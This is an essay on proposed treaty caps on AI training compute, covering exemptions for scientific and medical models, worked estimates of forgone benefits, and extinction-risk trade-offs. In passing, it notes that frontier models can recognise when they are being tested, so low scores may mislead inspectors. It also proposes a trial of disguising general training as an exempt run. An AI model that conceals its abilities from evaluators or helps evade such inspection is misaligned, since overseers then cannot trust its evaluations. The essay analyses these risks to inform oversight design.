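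A hospital may worry more about its patients' records. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data from the training site and requires a log of who viewed it. But if a hospital refuses access, the technical body may reject the training run. The hospital would have to satisfy its own country's privacy laws while letting foreign officials read its data.

An exemption might not cover new methods, because Article IV doesn't free exempt models from the draft's list of approved techniques. Inspectors could accept that a DNA model is safe and still refuse it because its network design is new.

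The EU has a procedure that the drafters could borrow. A developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. The developer must prove this and can submit test results, forecasts from smaller models, and details of the design and data. Promises to make a dangerous model safer don't count. If the Commission agrees and an important fact later changes, the developer must notify the Commission again. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that each case will always need individual assessment, even with detailed guidelines.

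### Three test cases

Three possible exemptions from a cap of 10^24 FLOP show how much the wording matters. The first exempts models for science or medicine. The second exempts models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP if at least 90% of their training tokens come from biological sequences or physical measurements. The third exempts models that can't do a wide range of tasks well.

| Model | Field clause | Data clause | Ability clause |
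|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| Protein-and-text model | exempt | not exempt | probably not exempt |
| Medical assistant built on a frontier model | exempt | not exempt | not exempt |

All three clauses would allow someone to train Evo 2 again, which is what most supporters of tool AI would want. But none of them makes the exemption depend on whether the training data includes viruses. Evo 2's developers chose to leave some viruses out, and a successor that included them would get the same exemption. The 2023 order would at least have required a report.

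A hypothetical protein-and-text model has 40 billion parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, 1.4 trillion from known proteins and 8.6 trillion from ordinary text. By the usual formula, that takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A chemist could describe an enzyme in English and ask the model to design it. The field clause would exempt the model as a scientific tool, even though the text alone accounts for 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the cap for a general assistant.

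This model would not qualify for an exemption under the data clause, but its developer would have a reasonable alternative. If the model trained on each protein six times, the developer could include about 930 billion tokens of text and stay within the 10% limit. That is around a hundred times as much text as GPT-2's training set contained, and may be enough for the model to understand requests about proteins. But a model that designs proteins from plain English would be easier for an amateur to misuse than Evo 2. The original model would probably not qualify under the ability clause either, but inspectors might not be sure until training was well under way.

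The medical assistant from the earlier hospital example is a general model that the group trains further on 150 billion tokens of medical text. This training uses 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the treaty's limit for older models. The field clause would allow it, but would also let a company train a completely new frontier model as the base for its next medical assistant, which would defeat the cap.

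The other two clauses would bar the hospital's medical training, but this would achieve very little. People can already use the general model under the treaty, and blocking the medical training wouldn't remove any of its general abilities. It would make more sense to measure what the extra training adds. The base model already exists, so inspectors could test it in advance on medicine and on unrelated tasks such as programming. They could repeat the tests after a short trial run and at the end of training, and allow the hospital to use the result only if the scores on unrelated tasks had hardly changed.

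Article IV may already permit this. It mentions exemptions from the 10^24 FLOP limit and presumed approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the hospital's run. But it doesn't mention the separate limit on further training, so an inspector could read it as either allowing or prohibiting the run.

### Whether exemptions would let general models through

A cap would make exemptions very valuable. If a medical model could use a hundred times as much compute as a general one, AI companies would have good reason to move into medicine, at least nominally. They could also build data centres for an exempt run and later use them for an illegal one. Someone who thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone might reasonably prefer no exemptions and accept the loss of a few biology models.

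The usual reply is that inspectors would notice a general model being trained under an exemption. This is fairly convincing for models of DNA or weather. Inspectors could scan all the data before training, and it would be hard to hide general abilities in a finished model that isn't supposed to produce language. A company could try to turn an exempt DNA model into an assistant through further training, but the limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow only about 420 billion tokens of text for a model of Evo 2's size. The company would gain little by doing this, because it could legally train a new language model with ten times as much compute.

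Inspection is much less reliable for models that learn from text. Medical textbooks and patient records teach a model to read, write and reason as well as to practise medicine, and no scan can separate these abilities. Reinforcement learning is even harder to inspect, because the model produces much of its own data during training, and inspectors can see only the tasks and the scoring program in advance. Testing the model as it trains would help, but some frontier models can recognise when they are being tested, so a low score might be unreliable.

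Nobody seems to have tried such inspections on a large training run whose developer was cheating. A trial would be fairly cheap. One team could hide text in the training data for a small DNA model, or train a general assistant and label it a medical one, and a second team with the access Article IV provides could try to detect the deception. The results would show whether a text-based medical exemption is worth the risk, and could be available before any government has to sign a treaty.

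## Estimating the benefit given up

Exemptions would reduce the benefits lost under a cap but couldn't eliminate the loss, because general models like those behind the mathematics results of 2026 wouldn't qualify for most exemptions. Anyone deciding whether to support a cap needs at least a rough estimate of what people would still lose. That estimate depends on the size of each benefit, the chance that it needs a model above the cap, the quality of the best substitute below the cap, and the length of the delay.

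### A worked example

If the benefit is measured per year, the four inputs combine like this:

expected loss = yearly benefit × chance that it needs a model above the cap × (1 − share the substitute provides) × years of delay

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a research system built on a very large model would find a drug for a lung disease, and each year of using the drug would give patients 20,000 extra years of healthy life in total. There is a 30% chance that nobody could find the drug with a model below the cap. In that case, researchers would still find a weaker drug that does half as much good, and the better one would arrive six years late:

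20,000 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 18,000 healthy years

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic | Range of the loss, in healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 9,000 to 36,000 |
| Chance that it needs a model above the cap | 5% | 30% | 80% | 3,000 to 48,000 |
| Share the substitute provides | 90% | 50% | 10% | 3,600 to 32,400 |
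| Delay | 1 year | 6 years | 30 years | 3,000 to 90,000 |

The delay has the largest effect, a 30-fold range, and the chance that the drug needs a large model has the second largest. The ranges are invented too, but the wide one for the delay is realistic. A model as capable as Grok 4 might fit under the lowest cap in less than three years, or never if governments stopped research on training methods. The yearly benefit is easier to estimate, because health services know roughly how many people have a disease.

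The estimated loss ranges from 50 healthy years, with every input at its optimistic value, to 864,000, with every input at its pessimistic value. A supporter and an opponent of a cap could both choose defensible inputs and reach totals that differ by a factor of 17,000, so a single total is not much use unless its author also gives the inputs.

### What shortens the delay

The delay ends when better methods let developers train a suitable model under the cap, when governments lift the cap, or when chemists find the drug with the tools they have, whichever happens first. If chemists would have found the drug in four years without the model, the cap can't delay it by more than four years.

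Slow clinical trials don't shorten the delay a cap causes, because a drug discovered six years late reaches patients six years late whether its trials take two years or ten. They do limit how much AI can speed up medicine by finding molecules faster. Rentosertib took over five and a half years to get from a chosen molecule to its Phase 3 trial, and finding a candidate typically takes three to four years before that. If AI had cut the search time to nothing, the time from the start of the search to Phase 3 would have fallen from about nine years to about five and a half. The Phase 3 trial itself and the regulator's review take further time. Rentosertib is only one drug, but some of this time is hard to avoid, since a trial that measures survival has to run long enough for survival to differ between the treatment and control groups.

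Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and already has 60 waiting. If a better model arrived six years late, the laboratory would be just as busy in the meantime. The delay would reduce the benefit only if the model's ideas were better than the ones in the queue.

### Whether science is short of better models

Queues like this seem to be common. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

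Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about a fifth more work, if the freed time were as productive as the rest. But Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's answers. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

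Self-reports can't show whether the extra hours led to more discoveries, or whether those discoveries were correct. They also can't be used to estimate the benefit lost under a cap, because the scientists compared working with current AI to working without it, while a cap would replace a future model with a weaker one. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, people could keep their existing assistants and, presumably, most of the seven hours.

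Records of what scientists do with AI avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of sessions with the ordinary Claude assistant, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Writing takes 16% of research time and accounts for 32% of sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is worst at, which includes most physical work. A language model sorted the sessions, and in a test it identified the exact task only 69% of the time. Broad differences like these should still hold despite those errors.

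Generating ideas made up only 4.2% of sessions, although the scientists in Anthropic's survey rated it the most important activity for discovery. This could mean that current models produce poor ideas, in which case better models would help a lot. It could also mean that scientists like to come up with ideas themselves, or that getting a good idea takes one short conversation.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz's experience fits the first explanation. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Claude applied his toolkit for exact calculations to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections Claude found were correct but uninteresting until experts in those fields suggested better questions. A more capable model might need less of this help.

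Mathematics, which saw a wave of AI proofs in 2026, is the clearest case of a field held back by the lack of better models. A computer can check a formal proof without any experiment. Hall contrasts this with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built fully virtual laboratories, told Hall that only a few kinds of real-world experiment, mostly in chemistry, can be automated so far, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as slow and expensive, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

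Better models can still help when laboratories are full. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare hypotheses with earlier results and so improve the design of the next experiment. If better choices raised the share of experiments that succeed from one in ten to two in ten, the same laboratory would make twice as many discoveries. The effect could be largest in medicine, where most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. But nobody has shown that the newest general models choose drug candidates that do better in trials, and it will take years to find out.

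A cap might also reduce the value of the specialised models it allows. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models mostly for writing, coding and analysis, and specialised models for prediction and simulation, so the two kinds complement each other. If so, a biologist with a worse assistant would get less out of a protein model. The study doesn't measure how much less, and a biologist may not need a frontier model to write code that runs AlphaFold.

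### Finished research and patients' health

Published papers are better evidence of benefit than hours saved, though still indirect. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools increase the impact of the scientists who use them but narrow the range of topics that science studies. Adding up individual gains would therefore overstate the benefit to science. Ambitious scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would make the tools look more effective than they are.

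Few AI systems have been tested in trials with patients, and the results so far aren't strong evidence that very large models are needed. The models behind rentosertib and the Swedish breast-screening software probably used less training compute than the lowest cap. The assistant in the Nairobi clinics reduced clinicians' errors but had no clear effect on how patients felt. It ran on a model that was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but smaller models now do better on health questions.

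This evidence is biased towards small models, because health outcomes take years to measure and only older systems have results. It supports a low estimate of the medical benefit a cap would have prevented so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

### The case for large gains

AI companies expect far more from future models. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) says AI could "dramatically accelerate" scientific discovery and the development of healthcare interventions. In OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the users surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so it measures expectations.

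Scientists who haven't signed up for an AI company's research plan may be less hopeful. In a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, 23% thought AI was currently having a positive effect on research and 31% thought it was having a negative one (reported in BizPac Review, 2026).

Anthropic's more careful study, whose lead authors include the economist Ben Jones, modelled how much AI would raise research output on a fixed budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports the results. If every scientist used current AI, output would be 1.41 times as high in chemistry and 1.96 times as high in computing. If AI could do every non-physical step, output would be three to four times as high in laboratory sciences and 15 to 16 times as high in some other fields, including computing.

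The difference between the two scenarios gives a rough upper estimate of the benefit lost if a cap kept AI at today's level. Chemistry would forgo a further two- to threefold increase, and computing about an eightfold one. Chemistry would gain less because laboratory scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so even if everything else took no time, they could do only two and a half times as many experiments. The model allows somewhat larger gains than this calculation. It doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses, and the paper presents the results as scenarios that depend on its assumptions.

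The larger gains would require a system that can carry out the intellectual part of a research project alone. About 40% of the 528 researchers Anthropic surveyed expect one by 2030, and 16% think it will never exist. Such a system could presumably do AI research too, and Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can do that. A more precise cap would still give up these gains, because the ability that would multiply scientific output is one the cap is meant to prevent.

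### What the two sides expect to lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in response to the Sanders–Casar bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs. He considers many of the worst risks speculative and says AI already has tangible benefits.

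Castro is right that better models can bring benefits that weaker ones can't, as the mathematics results suggest. But the tangible benefits come from existing models, which most of the proposed caps would let people keep. The benefits that a cap would prevent, like the risks, are predictions about future systems. The predictions of benefits may be better, because they extend a trend that is already producing results, but that trend is still weak in medicine.

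Representative Casar expects his bill to sacrifice few benefits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the potential for medical breakthroughs. Rentosertib is evidence for his view, because it shows that a small specialised model can contribute to a new drug. His view is less plausible if future breakthroughs depend on general research agents, which the bill's pause on advanced AI could delay. The bill would also ban systems that can help to design biological weapons, and a regulator might apply that ban to a biology model that vaccine researchers need.

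Aguirre expects AI tools to remain "an enormous industry" under his cap. Companies would make smaller models better, more varied and more specialised instead of building bigger ones, which he thinks would leave at least as much room for start-ups. In *Keep The Future Human*, he adds that science doesn't need a million digital geniuses, because millions of human scientists can do more with good tools. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues fits this view, since scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. His claim about the industry is easy to believe at his cap of 10^27 FLOP, because every assistant with a public compute estimate is below that level, but it would be harder to defend at 10^24. The size of the industry is also a poor measure of the benefits given up, and Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer.

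Scher and colleagues concede the most, accepting that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider racing towards superintelligence even riskier. Their case therefore allows for a large loss, but it depends on how long the loss lasts. They propose ending the halt when certain conditions are met instead of on a set date. These conditions include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems for years, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build advanced AI. They think a five-year pause might not be enough.

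### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

Aguirre argues that waiting would do much less harm than rushing because the benefits will still be available later. If advanced AI turns out to offer something that smaller tools can't, humanity can build it once it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still benefit.

This works well for knowledge. A theorem proved ten years late is about as useful as it would have been earlier, apart from what people could have built on it in the meantime. It works less well for medicine, because patients who die during the delay never benefit. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year delay. Most of them would have died even without the delay, but "almost everyone" is true only if it includes later generations. A delay therefore does the least direct harm in mathematics, where better models also seem to help most.

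How much risk a cap must remove to justify its cost depends on what AI would otherwise achieve. At one extreme, suppose superintelligence could give 20 more healthy years to everyone who would otherwise die. A 20-year halt would then cost:

(60 × 10^6) × 20 × 20 = 24 billion healthy years

The 8 billion people alive today have perhaps 40 years left each, or 320 billion in total. The halt would break even if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 7.5 percentage points. If the loss were instead a thousand drugs like the one in the first example, or 18 million healthy years, a reduction of about 0.006 percentage points would be enough.

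Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. If a halt removed all of that risk, it would be worth the benefits given up even in the extreme case, though not by much. The case for a halt would be far stronger if people who haven't been born yet were counted. But a halt might fail, and someone who considers the risk speculative, as Castro does, would expect it to reduce the risk much less.
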